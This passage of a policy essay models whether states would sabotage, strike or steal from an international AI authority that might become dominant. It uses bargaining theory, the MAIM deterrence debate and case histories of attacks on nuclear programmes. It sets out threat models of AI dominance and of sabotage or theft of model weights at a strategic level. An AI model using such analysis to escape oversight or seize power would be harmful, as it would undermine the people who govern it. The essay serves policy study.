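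The slaveholders said plainly that they were protecting slavery, though the language of guarantees and commitment can make them sound like an anxious minority that wanted only to be left alone. Mississippi's declaration of its reasons for secession says, "Our position is thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". Nor did they object to federal power in general, since they had demanded the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which sent federal officers into free states to seize people who had escaped. The theory helps explain when they acted but does not justify it. The Senate balance kept the peace among free citizens partly by keeping millions of others enslaved, who had no say in the bargain. The model would predict the same attack by a government that feared an AI authority whether that government was defending its people's independence or its own freedom to abuse them.

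The slaveholders probably did not have to act so soon, either. If southern senators had kept their seats, the Republicans would not have had a majority in the Senate. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1857 that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. A constitutional amendment abolishing slavery needed the consent of three-quarters of the states, so fifteen slave states voting together could have blocked it until the Union had sixty states, and it has only fifty today. Alexander Stephens of Georgia, who later became the Confederacy's vice president, argued in November 1860 that Lincoln would be too weak to do much harm.

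Slaveholders who looked further ahead feared that slavery would be worn down even without a constitutional amendment. But by seceding they gave up their votes in Congress and began a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. In December 1865, less than five years after South Carolina seceded, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country.

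## Who would strike, at what, and what it would achieve

States could do a great deal to an AI authority they feared without going to war. The actions below run from the mildest to the most destructive.

| Action | Who could do it | How visible it would be | What it would destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding money or supplies | Members, and any state whose firms supply chips or chipmaking equipment | Obvious once a payment or shipment failed to arrive | Nothing at first, though growth would slow |
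| Withdrawal | Members | Public, because it takes a formal notice | The authority's legal reach over one state |
| Seizure of machines | States that host data centres | Obvious within hours | Very little, because the machines would change hands intact |
| Sabotage | States with capable intelligence services, or insiders | Perhaps invisible, if it looked like a fault | Anything from one training run to a building full of equipment |
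| Missile strikes | States with long-range weapons | Unmistakable | Buildings, chips and the people inside |
| General war | Great powers | Unmistakable | Cities, and much of what the war was about |

Withholding supplies hurts the authority only if nobody else can replace them. Other members could easily cover one country's unpaid dues, but they would find it much harder to do without the Netherlands, which is on MacAskill and Hadshar's list of likely members and home to ASML, the firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. But an embargo would leave the authority with the chips it already had, and an authority a few months from dominance might not need any more.

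Withdrawal frees a state to build its own AI but does nothing to stop the authority's. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member with no prospect of building advanced AI would gain much less by leaving, and would lose its vote.

Hosts have a stronger option, because they can seize a data centre with police and keep what they take. But other members may treat the seizure as an act of war. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which belonged mainly to the British government and French investors. By early November Israel, Britain and France had invaded. A host that seized machines holding usable model weights would probably alarm the other members more than Egypt alarmed Britain and France. The host would have much less to gain if a kill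 switch disabled the machines.

Sabotage suits states outside the authority, which have no vote in it and no machines on their soil. If the authority cannot tell who did it, it will not know whom to punish, but it may also blame the wrong state or mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

The risk of a missile strike depends on whose territory it hits. Most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Data centres in smaller countries have less protection. The United States and Iran both attacked data centres in the Persian Gulf during their 2026 conflict, according to analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also reportedly threatened to attack the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates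 if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. Neither side was trying to stop the other from building advanced AI. One of the data centres hit handled banking transactions, and the threat against Stargate was meant to protect power stations. Still, governments at war now treat data centres as targets, and an authority that placed its machines in a small neutral country would rely on that country's air defences.

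### Obstruction as a substitute for war

In the simple bargaining model, the states either accept the authority's rise or fight. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) adds a third choice, in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to hold back a rival's growth. Liu and Wen explain that slowing the shift in power this way can solve the commitment problem.

The earlier example of a sudden jump shows how obstruction could prevent a war. The states could get 5 by fighting, and with a discount factor of 0.9 they accept at most an 11 percent chance per period that the authority becomes dominant. Suppose the chance is 20 percent, so they would attack. Now suppose they can halve it to 10 percent by harassing the authority, at a cost to themselves of 0.05 of the stake per period. If the authority still hands over the whole stake each period, waiting is worth

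1 − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 5

which is just enough to keep them from fighting. The authority has reason to put up with this. It gets nothing until it becomes dominant and everything afterwards, which is worth about 4.7 to it, compared with 3 if it fights.

Obstruction works only if the states lose little by carrying it out. If their losses were 0.1 of the stake per period, they would have to bring the risk below 9 percent, and if the losses were 0.5, they would have to remove the risk entirely. Both sides must also accept that the obstruction will continue for as long as the authority exists. If the authority answered each act of sabotage with a larger one, the obstruction meant to replace war would help cause it.

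Secrecy makes obstruction riskier. Schram's follow-up paper, *When Deterrence Fails*, models a rising state that chooses how fast to grow without knowing how well its rival can obstruct it. In this model, a rival that is better at obstruction can end up worse off because of how the rising state responds. States have good reason to hide what they can do to a computer network, since the target will fix any weakness it learns about. An AI authority would therefore have to guess how fast it could grow without being attacked, and it might guess too high.

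### Why each state might leave the attack to another

An attack that stopped the authority would benefit every state that feared it, but the attacker would bear most of the losses. Suppose stopping the authority is worth 5 in total, spread evenly over ten states, and whoever attacks loses 1. The ten states would gain 4 overall, but a state that attacked alone would lose 1 to gain 0.5, so none would do it. They could share the expense of the missiles more easily than the retaliation, which would fall on whoever fired them.

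States may hold back even when each would gain enough to attack alone. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose an attack would give each state twice what it costs the attacker, and that all of them must decide at the same time. A state that was alone in its fear would attack. If there are two such states, each hopes that the other will do it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each attacks with a 50 percent chance, so there is a 25 percent chance that nobody does. With ten states, each attacks with a chance of only about 7 percent, and the chance that nobody attacks rises to 46 percent. In general it is

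(cost ÷ gain)^(n/(n−1))

where n is the number of states. Adding enemies therefore makes the authority somewhat safer, provided that each new enemy could have relied on the others.

A state would strike alone if it stood to gain more than it would lose and could not count on anyone else to strike. Among the states outside an eight-democracy project, China fits this best. It has its own AI industry to protect and the means to do serious damage, and smaller outsiders could not strike effectively in its place. Russia also has the means, so China and Russia might each wait for the other. A small state with a bitter local quarrel might also strike alone if it thought the authority would side with its enemy.

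Two of the actions in the table can instead reward moving first. When several members host machines, the first to seize them may find them unguarded and working, while a member that waits may find them disabled. Hosts that expect others to act therefore have a reason to hurry, as depositors do in a bank run.

Sabotage that requires little sacrifice can also attract too many attackers, because one alarmed government can launch it even if all the others judge it a mistake. If each of ten states has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the authority is about to become dominant, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them makes it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. So states might leave a dangerous authority alone because a war would demand too much sacrifice from any one of them, yet sabotage a harmless one because a cyberattack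 would demand little.

### How much time an attack would have to buy

An attack on the authority's data centres is better understood as a way to delay it, whereas a war in the simple model settles everything for good. The authority's staff would remember how they built their systems, copies of the model weights might survive elsewhere, and members could buy new chips.

Whether the time is worth buying depends on four quantities besides the discount factor δ. Let q be the chance that the attack succeeds, s the share of the stake that the states then keep in each period of delay, c the one-off cost of attacking and T the number of periods gained. If the attack fails, or when the delay runs out, the states get nothing more. The attack is then worth

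qs(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) − c

The alternative to attacking is the best peace from the original example, which gives the states the whole stake for one period and nothing afterwards, and is worth 1. With δ = 0.9, q = 0.6, s = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the attack is worth 3 × (1 − 0.9^T) − 0.5. This exceeds 1 only if 0.9^T is less than a half, which requires a delay of more than about 6.6 periods. A strike that delays the authority by six periods is worse than accepting the peace, and one that delays it by seven is slightly better. Even a permanent success would make the attack worth only 2.5, half the value of fighting in the original example, where the winner took the whole stake.

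The delay needed is very sensitive to the other numbers. The next table keeps δ at 0.9 and the retained share at 0.5.

| Chance of success | Periods of delay needed if the attack costs 0.5 | Periods needed if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 14 | No delay is long enough |

Patience matters much less here than in the earlier calculations. With a 0.6 chance of success and a cost of 0.5, even extremely patient states would need a delay of at least five periods to justify a strike. A temporary delay gains them nothing in the distant future, however much they care about it.

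At δ = 0.9, a delay of only five periods would be enough for states that expected to be able to bargain or attack again on the same terms afterwards. But the terms would probably be worse the second time. An authority that survived one attack would spread out its machines, guard them better and hide some of them, and the governments hosting them would know which neighbour to watch. Past attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed effects on how fast the programmes recovered.

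Destroying an authority also brings back the unregulated AI race that led states to create it. In the earlier example, the founders joined because they valued that race at only 0.3 of the stake per period. If that is all they keep after a successful attack, the delay has to last about 17 periods, instead of seven, for the attack to be worthwhile. Outsiders who think the danger from AI is exaggerated would not count this loss, so they would be more willing to attack than members who joined because they feared AI.

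Nobody knows how long an attack on data centres would delay the authority. Destroying chips might delay it less than expected, because better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it had left. If improvements doubled what the authority got out of each chip every year, it could lose three-quarters of its chips and be back to its old strength in two years without replacing any. In practice, recovery would be slower, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. But the authority could also buy new chips, and a seven-year delay seems a lot to expect from a single attack.

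If the periods were months instead of years, a seven-month delay might be achievable, but a δ of 0.9 per month is equivalent to about 0.28 per year, so governments would have to be quite impatient. The case for an attack looks strongest in this calculation when the damage is lasting, such as when the attack cuts off the supply of new chips or persuades the authority's members to give up. It also looks stronger when the attacker needs only a short delay to finish something else, such as its own AI system or a safer site for its nuclear weapons.

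### Whether threatened sabotage could keep the peace

Some writers hope that the threat of attack will make attacks unnecessary. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone. In Delaney's summary, those powers will therefore stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They believe sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They argue that nobody has a reason to make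 a bid for dominance if everyone knows it will fail.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation would carry it out after an attack, when there is little doubt about who did what. Sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the project succeeds, so a government's threat to do it is only as good as its intelligence about the project, and the government must then deal with the response.

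*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the think tank RAND, also makes this point about intelligence. It argues that the United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so neither can credibly threaten to do it. It adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and predicts that such threats will do little to slow AI progress.

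What a strike would achieve depends partly on the number of targets. The Modern War Institute worries about an economy that depends on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses", far fewer than RAND's hundreds. An attacker could also wreck the one project it feared while leaving most of a country's AI industry standing. But a government that thought its biggest sites were in danger could move the most important work to smaller ones.

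An authority with a monopoly would differ from the American and Chinese projects in two ways that matter for MAIM. First, it would control all the most capable AI, perhaps at a small number of sites, so the objection about hundreds of targets would be weaker. Second, China and the United States can each threaten the other's AI, but outsiders to a monopoly would have no frontier project for the authority to threaten. It would have to deter them by threatening something else, such as their trade or territory, which could turn a dispute over AI into a wider war.

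Outsiders might nevertheless see their ability to sabotage the authority as their best protection. Members might even agree, and leave the authority somewhat exposed on purpose. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. The plan draws on the Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and is meant to discourage conflict without slowing American progress.

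In the delay calculation, resilience lowers the chance that an attack succeeds and shortens the delay it causes. At a 0.3 chance of success and a cost of 0.5, no delay would be long enough. But resilience takes time to build, and if states could see that their chance of success was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, they would have another reason to attack before it did. An authority that could survive a missile strike might also be able to survive its own members' attempt to close it down.

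### American planning for strikes on China

At least one Washington think tank has asked the US government to prepare for such an attack. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security. Stokes does not predict that AGI will arrive, but asks what the United States and China would do if it were imminent or already existed. The answer depends on which of four phases they are in:

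- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one of them is on the cusp of it
- one has it and the other does not
- both have it

These phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and then neither government would know which choices it faced.

Stokes wants Washington to rehearse when and how it would act against a Chinese AGI project. A country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The options also include military strikes on Chinese data centres, though Stokes acknowledges that these could start a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike data centres over what they might be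 used for in future.

The rest of Stokes's argument gives some reason for restraint. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence efficiently enough to compete with other methods, and this might sometimes fail, so AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. If the conversion takes years, the country that is behind has time to catch up, and attacking as soon as its rival builds AGI would be premature. Stokes also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. For a state that wants to restore the balance, theft has a clear advantage over bombing because it brings the thief up to the leader's level and may cause no damage that would provoke retaliation.

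Theft from an AI authority would be more harmful than it looks, because the thief would escape the authority's safety checks and other outsiders might soon follow. The authority would probably fear a successful thief more than a successful saboteur, because a saboteur would only delay it.

A plan like the one Stokes wants would help the United States find out whether it could locate and hit the right buildings. But China would learn of the effort and have a reason to hide its most advanced work, which would make a mistaken attack more likely. The same would happen if outsiders began to rehearse strikes on an AI authority.

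### When the authority would be the attacker

In the scenarios so far, states attack the authority. But the authority, or the members that control it, might strike first at a state that was building rival AI. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both possibilities by examining how American and Chinese leaders would react if they were about to lose the race to AGI, and if they had won it and then faced a challenger.

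In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine how governments would respond. They build a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, apply it to the development of AGI, and work through three scenarios that might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

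This is a judgement about a situation that has never existed, so it cannot be more reliable than the theory and history behind it, but it agrees with the bargaining model. Suppose an authority with a monopoly has a fighting value of 0.8 against an outsider, and the outsider's new AI project will reduce this to 0.75 next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 8 to the authority and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.5, or 7.75, so it attacks. States with a fighting value of 0.5 that faced the same loss of 0.05 would stay peaceful, because fighting would be worth 5 to them and the best peace 5.05.

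The stronger side is more easily provoked into striking because its rival has less to offer it. A state that could already expect half the stake can receive the other half as compensation, while an authority that could already expect 0.8 of the stake can receive only the remaining 0.2. This assumes that the outsider, as the rising side, makes the offers. An authority with a monopoly also knows that its own AI works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly may doubt that the danger is real.

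Burdette and Demelash were writing about rival countries. An authority with a monopoly would have a further reason to attack that no country has, because its job would be to stop other people's AI. Its leaders could describe a strike on a secret data centre as enforcement, much as Baruch described the punishment of a state that broke its agreement on atomic energy. A country that had signed the treaty would at least have accepted the rules, but to one that had not, the strike would look like any other preventive war.

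An authority might still be slower to attack than a single country. It would probably have to borrow its members' armed forces, and each member would prefer that another supply the bombers and face the retaliation. A vote would take time and might fail. These obstacles would disappear if the leading member could act alone in the authority's name, or if the treaty made punishment automatic.

Who the outsider is would matter even more. War with a nuclear-armed state could harm the members so much that their fighting value fell below zero, and then no rival project would be worth a strike. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it. An AI authority would be much more likely to bomb a country with a few thousand smuggled chips and no nuclear weapons than to bomb China.

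Leaders' beliefs about AGI could raise or lower the risk of preventive war. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's crisis exercises, participants who thought AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. They wanted it so quickly that the US government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that telling leaders how powerful AI may become, as people who work on AI policy naturally want to do, may make leaders who believe them more willing to start a war. Clark doesn't think this is a conclusive reason to stay silent.

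An outsider that expected the authority to strike would have reasons to hide its AI project, finish it quickly or attack first. If it attacked because the authority's bombers seemed about to take off, its attack would be preemptive, even though the authority's motive for sending them was preventive. A weak state would be more likely to hide its project. The authority would then be unable to tell a hospital's data centre from a weapons laboratory, and would feel the same pressure to strike on poor evidence that states would feel if they were watching the authority.

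## What attacks on nuclear programmes show about preventive war

No government has had to decide whether to bomb an AI authority, but several have faced a similar choice about a rival's nuclear programme. The rival may soon have a weapon that would strengthen it in every later dispute, and an attack will probably get harder the longer the government waits. Past decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes are therefore the closest thing to a record of how often states act on the reasoning in the bargaining models.

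### How often states attack, and how often they only consider it

The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered doing so. (Kreps is the same Sarah Kreps who thinks ambiguity is the main danger on the way to AGI.)

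States carried out 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. In the first, British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That count leaves out American and British missile attacks on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which were part of a long confrontation after the Gulf War.

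Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have attacked them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists at least nine pairs of countries in which one considered striking the other's nuclear sites but never did. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India dropped it at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Governments seldom publish plans they have abandoned, so the true number is probably higher.

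Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two have fought before, if the country building the bomb is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverge. A history of violence is typically necessary for an actual strike. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, about 2.8 times its standard error. This rules out a calculation error but not a flaw in the data.

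More surprisingly, neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to hold states back. But the analysis groups governments that only considered an attack with those that carried one out, and fear of the consequences may matter most when a government is deciding whether to go ahead. In Fuhrmann's survey, American officials decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and Indian officials worried about international condemnation.

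### Six decisions compared

The table sets two famous cases of restraint beside four attacks.

| Case | What the stronger side feared | Quality of its intelligence | Cost of attacking, expected or actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The end of its nuclear monopoly | Poor on timing | A third world war, with western Europe as the battlefield | No attack, and a Soviet test in 1949 |
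| United States and China, 1963–64 | A bolder China in Asia | Good on the test site, poor on the bomb | War with China and a quarrel with Moscow | No attack, and a Chinese test in 1964 |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | An enemy with several bombs | Good on the reactor, disputed on its purpose | 11 deaths and wide condemnation | Reactor destroyed, secret programme expanded |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | An Iraqi bomb within the decade | Wrong | Years of war | Government overthrown, no programme found |
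| Israel and Syria, 2007 | An enemy able to make plutonium | Very good | Very little | Reactor destroyed and apparently not replaced |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, from 2025 | An Iranian bomb | Good on the known plants, poor on what survived | A regional war and a fuel crisis | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

### Why the United States spared two rising rivals

By the logic of the models, the United States had a strong case for attacking the Soviet Union. It had the world's only nuclear weapons and knew that this monopoly would not last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it got far.

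But the American nuclear monopoly was a weaker military advantage than it looked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and had sent most of its soldiers home. It could have burned Soviet cities, but it could not have stopped the Soviet army from marching into western Europe. The danger also did not seem urgent. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. A government that expects to have four more years may never get as far as deciding whether to attack. Some Americans called for a strike in the 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union could have hit back, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

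China came closer to being a target. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered options including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or at least Soviet consent, but Khrushchev was not interested.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, then argued for leaving China alone. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance much, because the United States would still be far stronger and China would still be deterred. He also warned that an attack might miss hidden plants and would at best delay the programme. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked war to prevent it. China tested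 a bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they had not thought China could make enough of so soon.

A little over seven years after China's first nuclear test, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. The shift in power that Kennedy had feared turned out to be bearable, and Johnson's advisers had been right to doubt that it was worth a war. But they could not have known how well things would go, and many people outside China in the 1960s thought its leaders were reckless.

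### What Israel gained in Iraq and Syria

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 is the best-known preventive strike. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought another Holocaust on the Jewish people. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it began operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

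Experts still disagree about whether Iraq could have used Osirak to make a weapon. France had supplied it for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it. It would have been difficult to divert plutonium without French technicians or the inspectors noticing.

After the raid, France refused to help Iraq's programme, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count this refusal among the raid's indirect benefits. But Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. It grew from a few hundred people to several thousand, working at undeclared sites. When the United States bombed Iraq ten years later, it missed some of these sites because it did not know they existed or where they were. Saddam might have wanted a bomb in any case, but the timing suggests that the raid made him want it more urgently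 and led him to hide the work.

Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, ten years after Israel's attack, but much of the credit belongs to the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Had Saddam not invaded Kuwait, Iraq's secret programme might have produced a bomb within a few years, and Israel would have exchanged a reactor it could watch for a programme hidden from it. Crediting the attack with all ten years would satisfy the delay calculation for an attack on an AI authority, which needed about seven periods, but it would overstate what the attack achieved.

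The raid on Syria worked better. North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at al Kibar, in the eastern desert, and Israeli spies obtained photographs taken inside it. Israel asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would create "severe blowback". American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007 and stayed silent, which allowed Syria to avoid retaliating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments complained.

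Each country had relied on a single building that was not yet working and that it could not quickly replace. Neither could do much to Israel in return, and an attacker will rarely find a target this convenient.

### An invasion based on wrong intelligence

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war to stop Saddam from getting nuclear weapons. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 predicted that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. IAEA inspectors found no sign of a revived programme in the months before the invasion, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

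The Iraq War killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. It shows how much damage a mistaken preventive war can do, as the models of hidden arming predict, but it only partly fits those models because the Bush administration had other reasons to want Saddam gone. Stronger evidence that Iraq was not secretly arming might not have prevented the war.

North Korea's nuclear programme was more advanced than Iraq's at the time. North Korea was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was producing plutonium again within the year, but the United States did not attack it. North Korea could have shelled Seoul within minutes, while Iraq had no comparable means of retaliation.

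### Iran since June 2025

In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, largely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Their judgment held for thirteen years. Then in 2024 Israel and Iran struck each other's territory directly, and on June 13, 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined nine days later. The attack fits the article's finding that past violence between countries makes such attacks more likely, but it also shows that a history of violence can develop quickly.

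They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had its own experts to rebuild what it lost. Before the attack, the Washington Institute also expected some of Iran's capability to survive.

The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). It left unclear what had become of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated in February 2026 that about 440 kilograms of it were at Isfahan, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Other experts think some of it is at two other sites. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks,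 which a few people with a lorry could move if they could reach them.

The attack also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attack. The CIA's director says the United States knows exactly where the enriched uranium is (i24NEWS, *CIA chief*, 2026), but nobody outside a few governments can check this.

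*Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, described the Iranian programme as incapacitated after the first campaign. Three months after the paper appeared, on February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The second campaign came only eight months after the first, but it had wider aims, including a change of government in Tehran, so the short interval does not mean that Iran had rebuilt its programme.

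The second war is much more expensive than the first. Iran blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis, and American military spending on the war had reached about $48 billion by November. Ceasefires in April and June broke down, and talks have stalled. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that in early December Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while President Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent, roughly weapons grade, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

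Experts and officials cited by Ynet think the strikes slowed Iran's nuclear programme significantly without ending it. It is hard to tell from outside whether Iran wants a bomb more than it did before, but it has less reason to believe that stopping short of one will keep it safe.

At least four countries have also targeted scientists in nine nuclear programmes, according to an analysis from Georgia Tech, and ten scientists in Iran's programme died in attacks between 2007 and the start of the 2025 campaign. Killing a scientist takes fewer resources than a war and is easier to deny, so researchers at an AI authority might be in danger long before anyone fired a missile at its data centres.

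### Whether a coming power shift predicts war

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often power shifts lead to war, because historians rarely write about the shifts that passed peacefully. Statistical studies can include those shifts, but they need a measure of what leaders expected, and most data record only the power that states already had. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this with a model that forecasts each state's future power. As a state's expected chance of winning a future war increases, other states become more likely to start a war against it.

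That directly supports the theory, but a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Wars between any given pair of states are also so rare that the risk can remain small even after a large relative increase. If two rivals had a 0.2 percent chance of war in a normal year and a coming shift in power tripled it, the chance would still be only 0.6 percent.

Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state with a nuclear programme runs a greater risk of attack the closer it gets to having the bomb. Yet the strikes that delayed programmes most successfully came well before the target was close to a weapon, when the evidence is weakest and an attack is hardest to justify in law. Governments therefore tend to wait until they feel sure, and by then the programme has more sites and more people who know how to rebuild them. States watching an AI authority would face the same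 problem.

Critics think the theory makes decline sound more dangerous than it is. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) examined power transition theory, the idea that war comes when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. They found little support for its main predictions. No European or global power has been able to arrange the world to suit itself for long. Great powers have very rarely overtaken one another, and most of the transitions that did happen were peaceful.

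This is better evidence against grand theories of rise and fall than against the bargaining model, which predicts war only when power shifts quickly relative to the costs of fighting. Economies usually grow slowly enough for governments to adjust. Lebow and Valentino also find that no state has ever held lasting dominance, so there is no historical example of what states would fear most from an AI authority.

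Britain and France in the 1930s are harder for the theory to explain, because German power grew fast and they did not attack. Ripsman and Levy (2007) call this the preventive war that never happened. In their account, French leaders saw the danger but would not fight without Britain, while British leaders thought their forces were unready and hoped to use the time to rearm. The simplest model leaves out this reason to wait, that leaders may expect to recover their strength. France's reliance on Britain is also an example of one threatened state leaving the decision to another. The case shows that states often hold back, but it doesn't show that they are wise to, since waiting turned out badly.

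Sometimes a dominant state never decides whether to wage preventive war because it hasn't identified its challenger. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that it may struggle to tell which country that will be, partly because a rising state can be accommodating while it is weak. An AI authority could not rise unnoticed. Governments would state its purpose in its founding treaty, and they would be arguing about its power before it had any.

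States rarely attack to stop a shift in power, even when the shift would come from a nuclear weapon. They are most likely to attack when the target is an old enemy and too weak to hit back hard. The evidence that past enmity matters is statistical, while the evidence that weakness matters comes mainly from comparing a few cases, such as Iraq with North Korea.

### How an AI authority would differ from these targets

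An authority backed by great powers would be much stronger than any country whose nuclear programme Israel or the United States has attacked in peacetime. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for them. The closest case to an attack on a well-protected target was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at nuclear-armed Israel's Dimona nuclear site and missed. Judging by these cases, an outsider would be very unlikely to bomb an authority on American soil.

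The other predictors apply less well to an AI authority. It would have fought no wars itself, but it might inherit its members' enemies, such as China, which fought the United States in Korea. Being democratic may not protect it. In Fuhrmann's survey, every state that was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, which he attributes to the fear that autocrats will use the bomb recklessly. American and Israeli leaders have felt that fear strongly, but there is no reason to expect a coalition of democracies to reassure Chinese or Russian leaders.

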